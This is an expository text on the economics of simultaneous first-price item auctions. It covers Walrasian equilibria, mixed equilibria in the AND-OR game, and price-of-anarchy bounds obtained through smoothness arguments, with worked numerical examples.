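Take a Walrasian equilibrium with at least two buyers. Any unsold item has price zero, so we can give it to any buyer. That buyer already had a best set, so the free item doesn't change their utility. Now let every buyer bid the market price pⱼ on every item j, including items they don't want, and break ties according to the market allocation. Buyer i gets Sᵢ and pays p(Sᵢ), as in the market.

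Buyer i cannot do better with other bids. Someone else is bidding pⱼ on each item j, so any set T that buyer i wins costs at least p(T) and gives utility at most vᵢ(T) − p(T). In a Walrasian equilibrium this is no more than vᵢ(Sᵢ) − p(Sᵢ), which buyer i already gets.

For the other direction, start with a pure equilibrium of the auction and take the highest bid on each item as its price. Suppose these prices were not Walrasian. All the items have gone to somebody, so the only thing that can be wrong is that some buyer i would prefer another set T at these prices:

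vᵢ(T) − p(T) > vᵢ(Sᵢ) − p(Sᵢ).

Buyer i could then bid pⱼ + ε on each item j in T and 0 on everything else. Nobody else bids more than pⱼ on item j, so buyer i wins all of T and pays p(T) + |T|ε. If ε is small enough, buyer i's utility is still higher than before, which contradicts equilibrium. So every buyer gets a best set at the prices p, and the prices and allocation are Walrasian.

The second half justifies the questionable assumption in the first welfare theorem that a buyer could switch to another set at the current prices. In the auction, a buyer can win any set at almost exactly those prices by slightly outbidding the current winner of each item. Roughgarden and colleagues use this to prove efficiency directly for buyers who each want one item. They remark that the result may seem surprising, because finding the best allocation in this case is a non-trivial matching problem, which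 self-interested bidders solve.

### An example with two items

Two buyers each want only one item. Buyer 1 values A at 5 and B at 3, and buyer 2 values A at 4 and B at 1. Giving A to buyer 1 and B to buyer 2 yields a total value of 5 + 1 = 6. Swapping the items yields 3 + 4 = 7, which is the maximum, even though buyer 1 has the higher value for both items.

Let both buyers bid 2 on A and 0 on B, with ties on A going to buyer 2 and ties on B to buyer 1. Buyer 1 gets B for free and has a utility of 3. Buyer 2 gets A for 2 and has a utility of 2.

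- Buyer 1 can win A only by bidding more than 2, which leaves a utility just below 5 − 2 = 3. Winning B as well adds nothing. A higher bid on B would only mean paying for an item that is now free.
- Buyer 2 loses A with any bid below 2. Winning B instead takes a bid just above 0, for a utility just below 1. Winning both adds no value, and a higher bid on A costs more.

Neither buyer can gain, so this is a pure equilibrium with the highest possible welfare.

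The inefficient allocation can't be an equilibrium at any prices. Buyer 1 is content with A only if it costs at most 2 more than B, because A is worth only 2 more to buyer 1. Buyer 2 is content with B only if A costs at least 3 more than B, so the two buyers can't both be content.

The efficient allocation requires A's price to exceed B's by between 2 and 3, and many prices satisfy this. The highest are 4 for A and 2 for B. The seller's revenue can be anything from 2 to 6 while welfare is always 7, so the theorem determines total welfare but not how the seller and bidders divide it.

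### Why holding back demand doesn't pay

When everyone pays the same market-clearing price, large buyers often gain by asking for less than they want, because giving up one unit lowers the price they pay for the others (*Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions*, 2002). Hassidim and colleagues call their theorem somewhat counterintuitive for this reason.

Suppose there are two identical items. A large buyer values each at 10, and a small buyer wants only one, which they value at 6. In the auction with separate bids, it is an equilibrium for both buyers to bid 6 on each item, with ties going to the large buyer, who wins both for a utility of 8. If the large buyer gave up the second item, they would still have to pay 6 for the first, because the small buyer's bid on it would not change, and their utility would fall to 4.

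The same is true in every pure equilibrium. The winning bid on each item must equal the highest rival bid, or the winner would lower it. The rivals' bids therefore act as prices for the items, and a buyer's bid on one item doesn't change the price of another. Nash equilibrium requires only that no buyer can gain by changing their own bids while everyone else's stay fixed, so under this condition every buyer is a price-taker.

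The losing bids are the least plausible part of these equilibria. The small buyer gains nothing by bidding 6 on both items, and would pay 12 for items it values at 6 in total if the large buyer withdrew. Such bids may be weakly dominated, like Alice's bid of 1 in the single-item auction. Hassidim and colleagues defend only the equilibria with the lowest market-clearing prices, which bidders can approach with bids that are not dominated. Both examples above have these lowest prices.

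### What the proof uses

The proof works for almost any valuations, whether items are substitutes or complements, as long as extra items never lower a buyer's value. But it depends on the rules of the auction and on what buyers know.

Buyers must be able to bid separately on each item, because the proof has a buyer raise their bids on exactly the items in T and drop the rest. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) studies bidders who can choose only one number, which scales all their bids, so they can't raise their bid on one item without raising their bids on the others.

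The argument also requires winners to pay their own bids. Otherwise the price a winner pays can differ greatly from the price a rival would have to pay to take the item. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a buyer with value 1 could bid 10 and win for nothing if a rival with value 2 bids 0, but the rival would have to pay 10 to take the item.

Finally, bids must be predictable, because a buyer can bid just above the current price only if that price is definite. If rivals randomise, a buyer who wants to be sure of winning T must beat the highest bids they ever make, which can cost far more than T usually sells for. Roughgarden and colleagues note that no other proof can avoid this problem, because there are inefficient mixed equilibria even when all values are known. Private values cause the same difficulty, since rivals' bids then depend on values the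 buyer can't see, and so even a single item sometimes goes to a bidder who doesn't value it most.

The proof also fails if buyers have budgets or items have minimum prices. A buyer with a budget may prefer T but be unable to pay for it. With a minimum price, an item can stay unsold at a positive price, which a Walrasian equilibrium doesn't allow.

### When a pure equilibrium exists

The theorem covers pure equilibria, and the auction has one, under some tie-breaking rule, only if the market has a Walrasian equilibrium. The test for that, whether splitting items into fractions would raise the maximum welfare, can be made precise. Let x(i, S), between 0 and 1, be the share of set S that buyer i receives, and choose the shares to maximise

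Σ vᵢ(S) · x(i, S), summed over all buyers and sets.

In the configuration linear program, each buyer's shares add up to at most 1, and so do the shares of all the sets that contain a given item. If every share is 0 or 1, the solution is an ordinary allocation. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, in *Why Prices Need Algorithms*, use the standard result that a Walrasian equilibrium exists exactly when some optimal solution is an ordinary allocation.

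The reason is that prices place an upper limit on welfare, equal to the total price P of all the items plus the sum of the largest surplus πᵢ each buyer could get at those prices. *Walrasian's Characterization and a Universal Ascending Auction* (2016) writes out the dual of the linear program, which chooses prices to minimize this limit. By linear programming duality, the lowest limit equals the highest welfare with fractional shares.

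Suppose an ordinary allocation S₁, …, Sₙ reaches that welfare, and take the prices that give the lowest limit. Then

P + Σ πᵢ = Σ vᵢ(Sᵢ).

Each πᵢ is at least vᵢ(Sᵢ) − p(Sᵢ), and P is at least Σ p(Sᵢ). Since Σ πᵢ + P = Σ vᵢ(Sᵢ), both must hold with equality. So every buyer gets a best set at these prices and every unsold item has a price of zero, which makes this a Walrasian equilibrium. Conversely, in a Walrasian equilibrium the limit equals actual welfare, so fractional shares can't improve on it.

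Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2012), in *The AND-OR game*, study a market where this test is easy to apply. One buyer values two items at 1 as a pair and at 0 separately. The other wants only one item, and values either at v. If the pair buyer gets half of the pair and the other buyer gets half of each item, the total value is 0.5 + v. The best allocation of whole items is worth 1 or v, whichever is larger. Splitting the items therefore gives a higher total whenever v is above 0.5, and then no pure equilibrium exists. If v is at most 0.5, any price between v and 0.5 per item clears the market, and the pair buyer gets both. So a market with complements can have an efficient pure equilibrium, depending on the buyers' values.

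Duguet, Harks and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Regret Walrasian Equilibria for Combinatorial Markets*, add up how far each buyer falls short of their best choice at the going prices. In markets where extra items never hurt, the smallest possible total shortfall equals the gap between the best fractional welfare and the best ordinary welfare. With v = 0.75 the gap is 0.25. At a price of 0.50 per item, the pair buyer takes both and can do no better, while the other buyer misses out on a surplus of 0.25. If both buyers bid 0.50 on each item and ties favour the pair buyer, the auction is in an approximate equilibrium where nobody can gain more than 0.25 by bidding differently, and welfare is still optimal.

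Gross substitutes valuations guarantee an equilibrium whatever the particular values are. One way to see why is to start all prices at zero and slowly raise the price of any item that more than one buyer wants. In the example where buyer 1 values A at 5 and B at 3, and buyer 2 values them at 4 and 1, both buyers want A until its price reaches 2, when buyer 1 is willing to take B instead. With gross substitutes, a buyer never drops an item because the price of another has gone up, so once an item has attracted a buyer, there is always at least one buyer who wants it.

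This process fails with complements. With v = 0.75, the two buyers compete until both items cost 0.50. Above that price the pair buyer gives up on both items and the other buyer takes one, which leaves the remaining item unsold at a positive price.

Gul and Stacchetti (1999), in *Walrasian Equilibrium with Gross Substitutes*, show that when extra items never hurt, the condition is equivalent to a simpler one: whenever a buyer's set is not the best at the current prices, the buyer can improve it by adding one item, dropping one, or swapping one for another. The pair buyer fails this test. If the items cost 0.30 each, buying both gives a surplus of 0.40, but a buyer starting from nothing loses 0.30 by adding only one.

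Gul and Stacchetti's converse relies on adding buyers who each want a single item. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen use computational complexity to cover some classes that don't include all such buyers. If every market in a class has an equilibrium, one can find the best allocation by solving the dual program, which only requires repeatedly finding what each buyer would buy at given prices. So finding the best allocation can't be much harder than working out one buyer's best purchase. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, it is harder for budget-additive valuations, which add up item values up to a cap, so some markets with these valuations have no equilibrium. The same is true of valuations that add a bonus for certain pairs of items.

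An equilibrium always exists if there are only two items and every buyer sees them as complements. The AND-OR market can lack one because one buyer sees complements where the other sees substitutes. With three items, an equilibrium may not exist even if buyers agree about each pair, as in the market with three buyers who each want a different pair. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym (2024), in *The Economics of Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods*, trace this to a hidden disagreement about bundles.

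Their example has apples, bananas and coconuts, and every pair are complements. Suppose a shop sells bananas only together with an apple, though apples also trade alone. To get just a banana, you buy the bundle and sell the apple. If coconuts become more expensive, you want fewer bananas, so you sell fewer apples, which affects the market as if you wanted more apples. So apples and coconuts behave like substitutes for you, while other buyers still see them as complements. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym prove that, when each buyer wants at most one unit of each good, an equilibrium always exists if buyers agree in this wider sense about all the relevant bundles. For broad enough classes of valuations, this agreement is also necessary.

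The condition holds if coconuts complement apples only when the buyer also has bananas. Buyers who each want a particular stretch of neighbouring plots along a road meet it. If one of them wants the first and third plots without the second, the guarantee no longer holds.

Without a Walrasian equilibrium the auction can still take place, but the theorem holds only vacuously. In the AND-OR market with v = 0.75, whatever fixed bids the two buyers make, one of them wants to change. If the pair buyer bids at most 1 in total, its lower bid is at most 0.50, so the other buyer outbids it and the pair buyer pays for one useless item. The pair buyer would rather bid 0 on both. The other buyer can then win an item for almost nothing, but then the pair buyer could win both for only slightly more. Bidding more than 1 in total doesn't help the pair buyer, since the pair is worth only 1.

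## Buyers who need a whole bundle: mixed equilibria that waste value

When no market-clearing prices exist, any fixed set of bids leaves some buyer wanting to change their own, so buyers have reason to randomize their bids. Hassidim and colleagues show that mixed equilibria can waste much of the value that pure equilibria preserve.

Their main example is the AND-OR game, the two-item market from the previous section. The AND buyer wants the pair, worth 1, and the OR buyer wants either single item, worth v. If v is between 1/2 and 1, welfare is highest when the AND buyer gets both items, but no pure equilibrium exists. The AND buyer's two bids can total at most 1 without risking a loss, so the lower bid is at most 1/2 and the OR buyer can profitably beat it. The AND buyer then stops bidding, the price falls, and the AND buyer wants to bid again.

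### Does a mixed equilibrium exist?

Nash's theorem covers games with finitely many strategies, so it does not apply to auctions where a bid can be any amount. Extensions to infinitely many strategies require payoffs to change gradually, but in an auction they jump whenever one bid overtakes another. Such jumps can rule out equilibrium. Suppose two players each name a number from 0 to 1 and the higher number wins, except that naming 1 loses. Each player wants to be closer to 1 than the other without reaching it, and the game has no mixed equilibrium, not even an approximate one.

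Hassidim and colleagues rely on a 1990 theorem by Leo Simon and William Zame, which handles the jumps in payoffs by leaving the outcome of ties open. When no two bids tie, small changes in the bids change payoffs only slightly. At a tie, the theorem allows any random mixture of the outcomes that would follow if the tied bids moved slightly apart. It guarantees that, for any valuations, the auction has a mixed equilibrium under some tie-breaking rule, which may itself be random.

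The wrong tie-breaking rule can leave an auction with no equilibrium. Suppose one buyer values either of two items at 1, and a rival values neither but wins all ties. The first buyer has to bid more than 0 to win, but wants to bid as little as possible. With a single item, the rival could hold the price up by making random bids that always lose. With two items, the first buyer can switch to the item it has been ignoring. The rival must be bidding 0 there, since with any positive bid it would win and pay for a worthless item. A tiny bid then wins, but an even smaller one would be better, so no equilibrium exists. This matters little in practice, because a bid of one cent is almost optimal. Hassidim and colleagues suspected that approximate equilibria exist under every tie-breaking rule but could not prove it.

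### The equilibrium of the AND-OR game

Suppose the AND buyer bids the same random amount y on both items. The OR buyer picks one item by tossing a coin, bids a random amount x on it, and bids 0 on the other. All bids lie between 0 and 1/2, because an AND buyer who won both items by bidding 1/2 on each would pay 1 for the pair.

Let F(x) be the probability that the AND buyer's bid is at most x. An OR buyer who bids x wins with this probability and earns (v − x)F(x) on average. To be willing to randomise, it must earn the same from every bid it uses. A bid of 1/2 always wins and earns v − 1/2, so

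F(x) = (v − 1/2)/(v − x).

Now let G(y) be the probability that the OR buyer's bid is at most y. An AND buyer who bids y on both items always wins the item that the OR buyer ignores, and pays y for it. With probability G(y) it also wins the other item, which costs another y but completes a pair worth 1. Its expected profit is therefore G(y)(1 − y) − y. A bid of 0 earns nothing, so this must be zero for every y, which gives

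G(y) = y/(1 − y).

At y = 1/2 this equals 1, as it should.

Neither buyer can gain by bidding in another pattern. If the OR buyer bid on both items, its lower bid could win only when its higher bid also won, so it would pay for an item it doesn't need. If the AND buyer bid different amounts y and z, its profit would be the average of G(y)(1 − y) − y and G(z)(1 − z) − z, both of which are zero. The equilibrium holds under any tie-breaking rule because the OR buyer bids any particular amount with probability zero.

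With v = 0.75, the AND buyer bids 0 a third of the time. To find how often it wins both items, multiply the density of its bid by the chance that this bid beats the OR buyer's, and integrate over bids from 0 to 1/2:

∫ 0.25/(0.75 − y)² × y/(1 − y) dy = 2 − 4 ln 1.5 ≈ 0.378.

The OR buyer wins the rest of the time, so expected welfare is 0.378 × 1 + 0.622 × 0.75 ≈ 0.845. The optimum is 1, so the equilibrium achieves about 84% of it, and the ratio of optimal to expected welfare is 1.18.

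About 29% of the time, the AND buyer pays for one item but doesn't get the other. Roughgarden and colleagues call this risk the exposure problem. Here the resulting losses cancel out the AND buyer's gains, so its expected profit is zero. The OR buyer makes 0.25 on average, and the seller collects about 0.595.

For any v above 1/2 other than 1, the AND buyer wins with probability

[(v − 1/2) ln(2 − 1/v) + (1 − v)/2] / (1 − v)².

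| Value of one item to the OR buyer | AND buyer wins | Expected welfare | Optimum | Optimum divided by welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 56% | 0.825 | 1 | 1.21 (83%) |
| 0.75 | 38% | 0.845 | 1 | 1.18 (84%) |
| 0.90 | 29% | 0.929 | 1 | 1.08 (93%) |
| 1.00 | 25% | 1 | 1 | 1 (100%) |
| 2.00 | 11% | 1.892 | 2 | 1.06 (95%) |

The loss is greatest at v ≈ 0.643, where the optimal welfare is 1.22 times the expected equilibrium welfare, so the equilibrium achieves about 82% of the optimum. The loss disappears as v falls to 1/2, because the AND buyer then almost always wins, and at v = 1, because it no longer matters who wins. When v is above 1, the OR buyer should win, and value is lost when the AND buyer occasionally wins instead. One theorem in the original paper gives expected welfare as v − 1/2, but that is only the buyers' combined profit, without the seller's revenue.

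In their later paper on the AND-OR game, Hassidim and colleagues prove that expected payments, profits and welfare are the same in every equilibrium, provided that the tie-breaking rule for one item doesn't depend on the bids for the other. The OR buyer has only one equilibrium strategy. The AND buyer has several, which link its two bids differently but all use the same distribution of bids on each item. The figures in the table therefore describe the best equilibrium as well as the worst.

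The proof starts by rearranging the AND buyer's random bids so that a high bid on one item always goes with a high bid on the other. This changes neither the chance of winning each item nor the expected payments, and it can only raise the chance of winning both. The rearranged strategy is still part of an equilibrium. Against it, the OR buyer gains nothing from a second bid, so it bids on one item at a time. The AND buyer must then bid the same amount on both items. Both buyers' bid distributions follow from the requirement that every bid a buyer uses earn the same profit. Economists had earlier found particular mixed equilibria for related auctions, such as one with three items and two buyers who each need at least two, but had not found all the equilibria.

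### Random bids without waste

A mixed equilibrium need not waste value. In one market with three buyers and three items, each buyer values a different pair at 1. This market has no pure equilibrium either, but Hassidim and colleagues show that it has a mixed equilibrium in which each buyer draws one number uniformly between 0 and 1/2 and bids it on both of their items.

A buyer who bids x on both items faces a different rival on each and wins each with probability 2x. They win the pair with probability 4x² and pay 2 × x × 2x = 4x² on average, so their expected profit is zero whatever x is. A buyer who bids different amounts y and z loses 2(y − z)² on average. The buyer who draws the highest number always outbids both rivals and gets a complete pair. Only one buyer can have a pair, so welfare is always at its maximum of 1.

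Random bids do no harm here because all three buyers are equally good winners, but competition among them can waste value when it keeps out buyers who should win. An example is two copies of this market, with six items in all, plus three new buyers who each want one particular item from each copy, again with a value of 1 for the pair. If no two of the new buyers want the same item, the best allocation serves all three and ignores the original six, for a welfare of 3. But the original buyers bid high enough that a buyer facing only one of them on each item would make no profit, and the new buyers face two on each item. The new buyers therefore bid nothing, and welfare is 2. This is the smallest case of a construction by Feige, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *A Unifying Hierarchy of Valuations with Complements and Substitutes*.

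### Many items

The loss grows with the size of the bundle. Suppose there are m items, the AND buyer values all of them together at 1 and anything less at 0, and the OR buyer still wants just one. If v is above 1/m, no pure equilibrium exists, but there is a mixed one like the one for two items. The AND buyer bids the same random amount on every item, and the OR buyer bids on one item chosen at random:

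F(y) = (v − 1/m)/(v − y) and G(x) = (m − 1)x/(1 − x), for bids between 0 and 1/m.

The AND buyer now pays for m − 1 useless items whenever it misses the last one.

Hassidim and colleagues set v = 1/√m, so the AND buyer bids 0 with probability 1 − 1/√m. The OR buyer's value adds at most 1/√m to expected welfare and the AND buyer's occasional wins add at most another 1/√m, for a total of at most 2/√m. The optimum is still 1, so the price of anarchy is at least √m/2. With 100 items, the OR buyer values an item at 0.10, the AND buyer bids 0 with probability 0.9, and expected welfare is about 0.15.

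With a slightly larger v, every equilibrium is bad. Let v = √(log m / m), with logarithms to base 2. In any equilibrium, the AND buyer's bids never total more than 1, because such bids would lose money unless the OR buyer always paid more than 1 to beat them. So fewer than half of the AND buyer's bids can be above 2/m. If the OR buyer picks log m items at random and bids just over 2/m on each, the probability that it wins none of them is at most 1/m. It pays at most about 2(log m)/m.

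Now let α be the probability that the AND buyer wins everything. The OR buyer's equilibrium profit is at most (1 − α)v, and it must be at least what it could earn from the strategy above:

(1 − α)v ≥ (1 − 1/m)v − 2(log m)/m.

This gives α ≤ 1/m + 2√(log m / m). Welfare is at most v + α, or about 3√(log m / m), so the price of stability is at least roughly √(m / log m)/3, which grows without limit as items are added. With 1,024 items, v is about 0.099 and no equilibrium reaches 30% of the optimum.

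### A grid with a good and a bad equilibrium

In other markets with complements, the loss is avoidable. One such market has m items arranged in a square grid with ℓ = √m rows and ℓ columns. Each row and each column has its own buyer, who values the whole line at ℓ and anything less at 0. Every row shares an item with every column, so the auction cannot satisfy both a row buyer and a column buyer. The best allocation serves all the row buyers or all the column buyers, for a welfare of ℓ × ℓ = m.

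A price of 1 per item clears this market. It is a pure equilibrium for everyone to bid 1 on each item they want, with the row buyers winning ties. This equilibrium has the highest possible welfare, so the price of stability is 1.

Hassidim and colleagues show that the same market also has a mixed equilibrium in which each buyer draws a number between 0 and 1 and bids it on every item in their line. The number is at most x with probability x^(1/(ℓ−1)). A buyer who bids x beats all ℓ crossing rivals with probability x^(ℓ/(ℓ−1)), so their expected value is ℓ·x^(ℓ/(ℓ−1)). Their expected payment is the same, and bidding different amounts on different items only lowers their profit.

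We can find the welfare by ranking all 2ℓ bids from highest to lowest. If the highest bid is from a row buyer, that buyer and any row buyers directly after them get their rows. The first column buyer in the ranking then takes an item from every remaining row, so no one else gets a full line. Row and column buyers are about equally likely to come next, so on average fewer than two buyers get their line. With 100 items, expected welfare is about 18 and the optimum is 100. In general, the pure equilibrium has at least √m/2 times the welfare of the mixed one.

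The pure equilibrium relies on breaking all ties in favour of the row buyers, or all in favour of the column buyers. In the mixed equilibrium nothing coordinates the two groups, and they prevent each other from completing their bundles.

### How large the loss can be

Hassidim and colleagues also prove that, for any valuations, every mixed equilibrium has a price of anarchy of at most 4m. The proof needs only one alternative bid per buyer.

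Take an allocation with the highest possible welfare and let Sᵢ\* be buyer i's set in it, containing kᵢ items. Let rᵢ be the expected total price of those items in equilibrium, whoever wins them. By Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative random amount is at most twice its average at least half the time, their total price is at most 2rᵢ with probability at least 1/2. If buyer i bids just over 2rᵢ on every item in Sᵢ\* and 0 on the rest, they win the whole set at least half the time and pay at most about 2kᵢrᵢ. In equilibrium this can't beat their actual expected utility uᵢ, so

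uᵢ ≥ vᵢ(Sᵢ\*)/2 − 2kᵢrᵢ.

Double this and add it up over all buyers. Since each kᵢ is at most m, and the rᵢ add up to at most the seller's expected revenue R,

optimal welfare ≤ 2 Σ uᵢ + 4mR ≤ 4m (Σ uᵢ + R).

The amount in the last brackets is equilibrium welfare, which completes the proof. The alternative bid depends only on average prices, so the argument also covers coarse correlated equilibria. When valuations are private and possibly correlated, Hassidim and colleagues give a much weaker bound of 4mn + 2, where n is the number of buyers.

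Most real bundles are smaller than the whole market, and Feige and colleagues replace the number of items with a measure of how complementary the items are. A valuation has level k if it is the maximum of several simpler valuations, each of which adds up non-negative values for groups of at most k items. Level 1 is the XOS class and level m covers every valuation. A telecoms company that wants the same frequency band in two neighbouring regions, and doesn't care which band, has level 2.

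At level k the price of anarchy is at most 2k for any number of items, and this also holds for private values if they are independent. For k = 2 a more exact formula gives 3.26, which guarantees 31% of the best possible welfare. The proof extends the one above. If a buyer instead bids 2k times the average price of each item in their best set, they lose any one item with probability at most 1/(2k), so they lose some item from a given group of up to k items at most half the time. This gives a bound of 4k, and choosing the bids more carefully improves it to 2k. The six-item example, extended from pairs to bundles of k items, has a price of anarchy of k − 1 + 1/k, so the 2k bound is within about a factor of two of the best possible.

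Setting k = m improves the general limit from 4m to 2m, but the worst known examples lose only a factor of about √m/2. The six-item construction doesn't narrow this gap, because it needs about k³ items to produce a loss of about k. *Simple Mechanisms for Agents with Complements* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2016) still reported a lower bound of order √m and an upper bound of order m, and no later work appears to have closed the gap.

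They do reach order √m with a different auction, which picks one of two formats at random. The first sells all the items as a single lot by first-price auction. In the second, each buyer names a price per item, and buyers then take turns, from the highest price to the lowest, choosing any of the remaining items and paying their own price for each. The price of anarchy is at most 4√m/(1 − 1/e), or about 6.3√m. Selling everything as one lot suits buyers with large bundles. At most √m buyers can each receive √m items or more, so the one who values the lot most accounts for at least 1/√m of their combined value. If the auctioneer ran both formats and kept the better outcome, instead of choosing a format at random, the loss could be of order m.

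No simple auction can avoid the problem entirely, where "simple" means that the number of bids each buyer submits grows more slowly than exponentially in m. Roughgarden and colleagues explain that if every equilibrium of such an auction had high welfare, buyers could find a good allocation by exchanging fairly little information. But Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira had already proved that, for general valuations, guaranteeing any constant share of the optimum takes an exponential amount of communication. The conclusion holds for approximate equilibria, in which a buyer's bid may be slightly worse than a best reply. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) gives a stronger result: with n buyers and enough items, no simple auction can guarantee more than 1/n of the optimum, a share guaranteed by simply giving everything to the buyer who values it most.

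Only complements cause this kind of loss. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012) proves that when two sets of items together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values, the price of anarchy is at most 2, so equilibria achieve at least 50% of the maximum total value, whatever the number of items.

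## Buyers who see items as substitutes: how much mixed equilibria can lose

Suppose a seller offers n items in separate first-price auctions to n buyers, each of whom wants just one item and values any of them at 1. Welfare is highest, at n, when every buyer gets an item. In 1979 Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Weber studied a version of this market in which each buyer can bid on only one item. Roughgarden and colleagues report that this version has a symmetric mixed equilibrium whose welfare falls towards 63% of the optimum as n grows.

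With two buyers and two items, each buyer tosses a coin to pick an item and then bids a random amount between 0 and 1/2 on it. The bid is at most x with probability x/(1 − x). A buyer who bids x is sure to win if the rival picked the other item, and otherwise wins with probability x/(1 − x). The overall chance of winning is therefore 1/(2(1 − x)), and the buyer gains 1 − x from winning, so the expected profit is 1/2 for every x. Half the time both buyers pick the same item and the other gets no bids, so expected welfare is 1.5, compared with an optimum of 2.

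With n buyers, each item attracts no bids with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. This is 25% for two buyers and 35% for ten, and it approaches 1/e, about 37%, as n grows. Each buyer could get a different item for free, but they have no way to agree on who bids where.

The limit of one bid per buyer matters because, without it, a buyer could put a tiny bid on every item and get one for almost nothing. The n − 1 rivals always leave at least one item without a bid. It is therefore not obvious how much buyers lose when they can bid on everything, but for XOS valuations, which include all submodular ones, the loss is still at most 37%.

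### One item and a bid of half the value

The smoothness argument proves this using only the fact that no buyer in equilibrium gains from one particular change of bid, so there is no need to solve for any equilibrium. Roughgarden (2014), in *The Price of Anarchy in First-Price Auctions*, starts with a single item and the simplest such change, bidding half your value.

Take any list of bids b and let p be the highest of them. Let Bob be the buyer with the highest value, v, and suppose he alone switches to a bid of v/2.

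- If he wins, his utility is v/2, which is at least v/2 − p.
- If he loses, someone else bid at least v/2, so v/2 − p is zero or less. His utility is 0, which is at least that.

Either way, Bob gets at least v/2 − p. Any other buyer who switched to half their own value would get at least 0, because they would pay less than the item is worth to them. Adding up over all the buyers gives

Σ uᵢ(vᵢ/2, b₋ᵢ) ≥ v/2 − p.

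This inequality holds for every list of bids, whether or not it is an equilibrium. If b is an equilibrium, nobody gains by switching, so the buyers' actual utilities also add up to at least v/2 − p. Welfare is the sum of these utilities plus the seller's revenue, p. Hence

welfare = Σ uᵢ(b) + p ≥ v/2.

The price cancels out, as it does in the proof of the first welfare theorem. If the price is low, the buyers' utilities must already be high, because Bob could have bought at that price, and if the price is high, so is the seller's revenue. The optimal welfare is v, so the price of anarchy is at most 2, which means that equilibrium welfare is at least 50% of the optimum.

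### A better random bid

If Bob bids half his value, he pays more than he needs to when the price is low and loses whenever the price is above v/2. *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2012) improves on this by having him bid a random amount x between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v, about 0.63v, with probability density 1/(v − x). The density integrates to ln v − ln(v/e) = 1.

Bob wins whenever x is above the highest rival bid, which is at most p, and then gains v − x. His expected utility is therefore at least

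∫ (v − x) × 1/(v − x) dx = (1 − 1/e)v − p,

where the integral runs from p to (1 − 1/e)v. The two factors cancel, so the integral is just the length of the interval. If p is above (1 − 1/e)v, the right-hand side is negative and Bob, who never loses money, still does at least as well. The other buyers can bid 0. The rest of the proof is unchanged, with 1 − 1/e in place of 1/2, so the price of anarchy is at most e/(e − 1), or 1.58 (63%).

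No other random bid gives a better constant, as Christodoulou and colleagues show in *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* using the prices that are hardest to bid against. Suppose the highest rival bid is at most x with probability v/(e(v − x)), for x from 0 to (1 − 1/e)v. Every bid in this range earns v/e on average, about 0.37v, and higher bids earn less. The highest rival bid averages (1 − 2/e)v, about 0.26v. The bidder's average utility and the average highest rival bid therefore sum to at most (1 − 1/e)v, so no way of bidding can guarantee a larger sum.

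With a single item, the true loss is smaller in the most common cases, but with many items buyers can face these worst-case prices in equilibrium.

The same method works for other auctions. Syrgkanis and Tardos call an auction (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any valuations, there are alternative bids with which the buyers' utilities add up to at least

λ × optimal welfare − μ × revenue,

whatever the current bids are. Each buyer's utility here assumes that only that buyer switches. Equilibrium welfare is then at least λ/max(1, μ) of the optimum, provided that buyers can stay out of the auction. A first-price auction is (1 − 1/e, 1)-smooth. An all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids, is (1/2, 1)-smooth. To see this, let Bob bid a random amount spread evenly between 0 and v. He pays v/2 on average and wins with probability at least 1 − p/v, so he gets at least v/2 − p. The price of anarchy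 is therefore at most 2 (50%), although an all-pay auction has no pure equilibria at all.

### From one item to many

With many items, a buyer needs an alternative bid for each one. If her valuation is XOS, she can construct these bids by splitting a set's value among its items. Let Sᵢ\* be buyer i's set in the best allocation, and let aᵢⱼ be item j's share of that set's value. The buyer bids on each item in Sᵢ\* as if it were sold in a separate auction and worth aᵢⱼ, and bids 0 on every other item.

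Suppose a buyer values any one or two of three items at 2 and all three at 3. If the best allocation gives this buyer all three, each item's share is 1, and the half-value version of the bid is 0.50 on each. The shares of the items the buyer wins never add up to more than the buyer's value for those items. If the buyer wins only two, the shares add up to 2 and the value is 2. If the buyer wins only one, its share is 1 and its value is 2.

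The one-item inequality now applies to each item j, with a highest bid of pⱼ. If buyer i gets item j in the best allocation, the switch earns at least (1 − 1/e)aᵢⱼ − pⱼ on that item. Over all items, the shares add up to the optimal welfare and the prices add up to the revenue, so if bᵢ\* is buyer i's alternative bid,

Σ uᵢ(bᵢ\*, b₋ᵢ) ≥ (1 − 1/e) × optimal welfare − revenue.

This is the same inequality as for one item, with the same constants, however many items there are. Syrgkanis and Tardos call this step composition and prove it for any smooth auctions that run at the same time. For first-price auctions, their result raised the guarantee from the 25% proved earlier by Hassidim and colleagues to 63%.

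The guarantee is weaker if the seller auctions the items one after another. Changing an early bid may affect the prices of later items, so the proof considers a buyer who bids as in equilibrium until the item they want comes up, and only then deviates. When each buyer wants only one item, this gives a price of anarchy of at most 3.16, meaning that equilibrium welfare is at least about 32% of the optimum.

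### Random bids, learning and private values

So far b has been a fixed list of bids. The result also covers much less predictable behaviour, and how far it extends depends on what a buyer has to know to make the alternative bid.

| The alternative bid depends on | The guarantee covers |
|---|---|
| The rivals' actual bids | Pure equilibria |
| Everyone's valuations, but nobody's bids | Mixed and coarse correlated equilibria, no-regret learning, and Bayes-Nash equilibria with independent valuations |
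| The buyer's own valuation only | All of these, and Bayes-Nash equilibria with correlated valuations |

The first row shows the switch used earlier for pure equilibria, bidding just above the current price. The bids in the smoothness argument don't depend on rivals' bids, so we can average both sides of the inequality over the equilibrium distribution. The left side then gives the buyers' expected utility from switches they could have made in advance. In a mixed or coarse correlated equilibrium, no such switch raises a buyer's expected utility, so expected welfare is at least 63% of the optimum.

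The argument for learning is similar. Suppose the same buyers, with the same valuations, repeat the auction many times, and each has no regret. The alternative bid in the proof is a random mixture of fixed bids, so in the long run it would not have earned any buyer more than their actual bids did. Averaging the smoothness inequality over the rounds then shows that average welfare is eventually at least 63% of the optimum. The buyers don't need to reach an equilibrium or know each other's valuations. They don't need to know the alternative bid either, since a no-regret rule does as well in the long run as every fixed bid.

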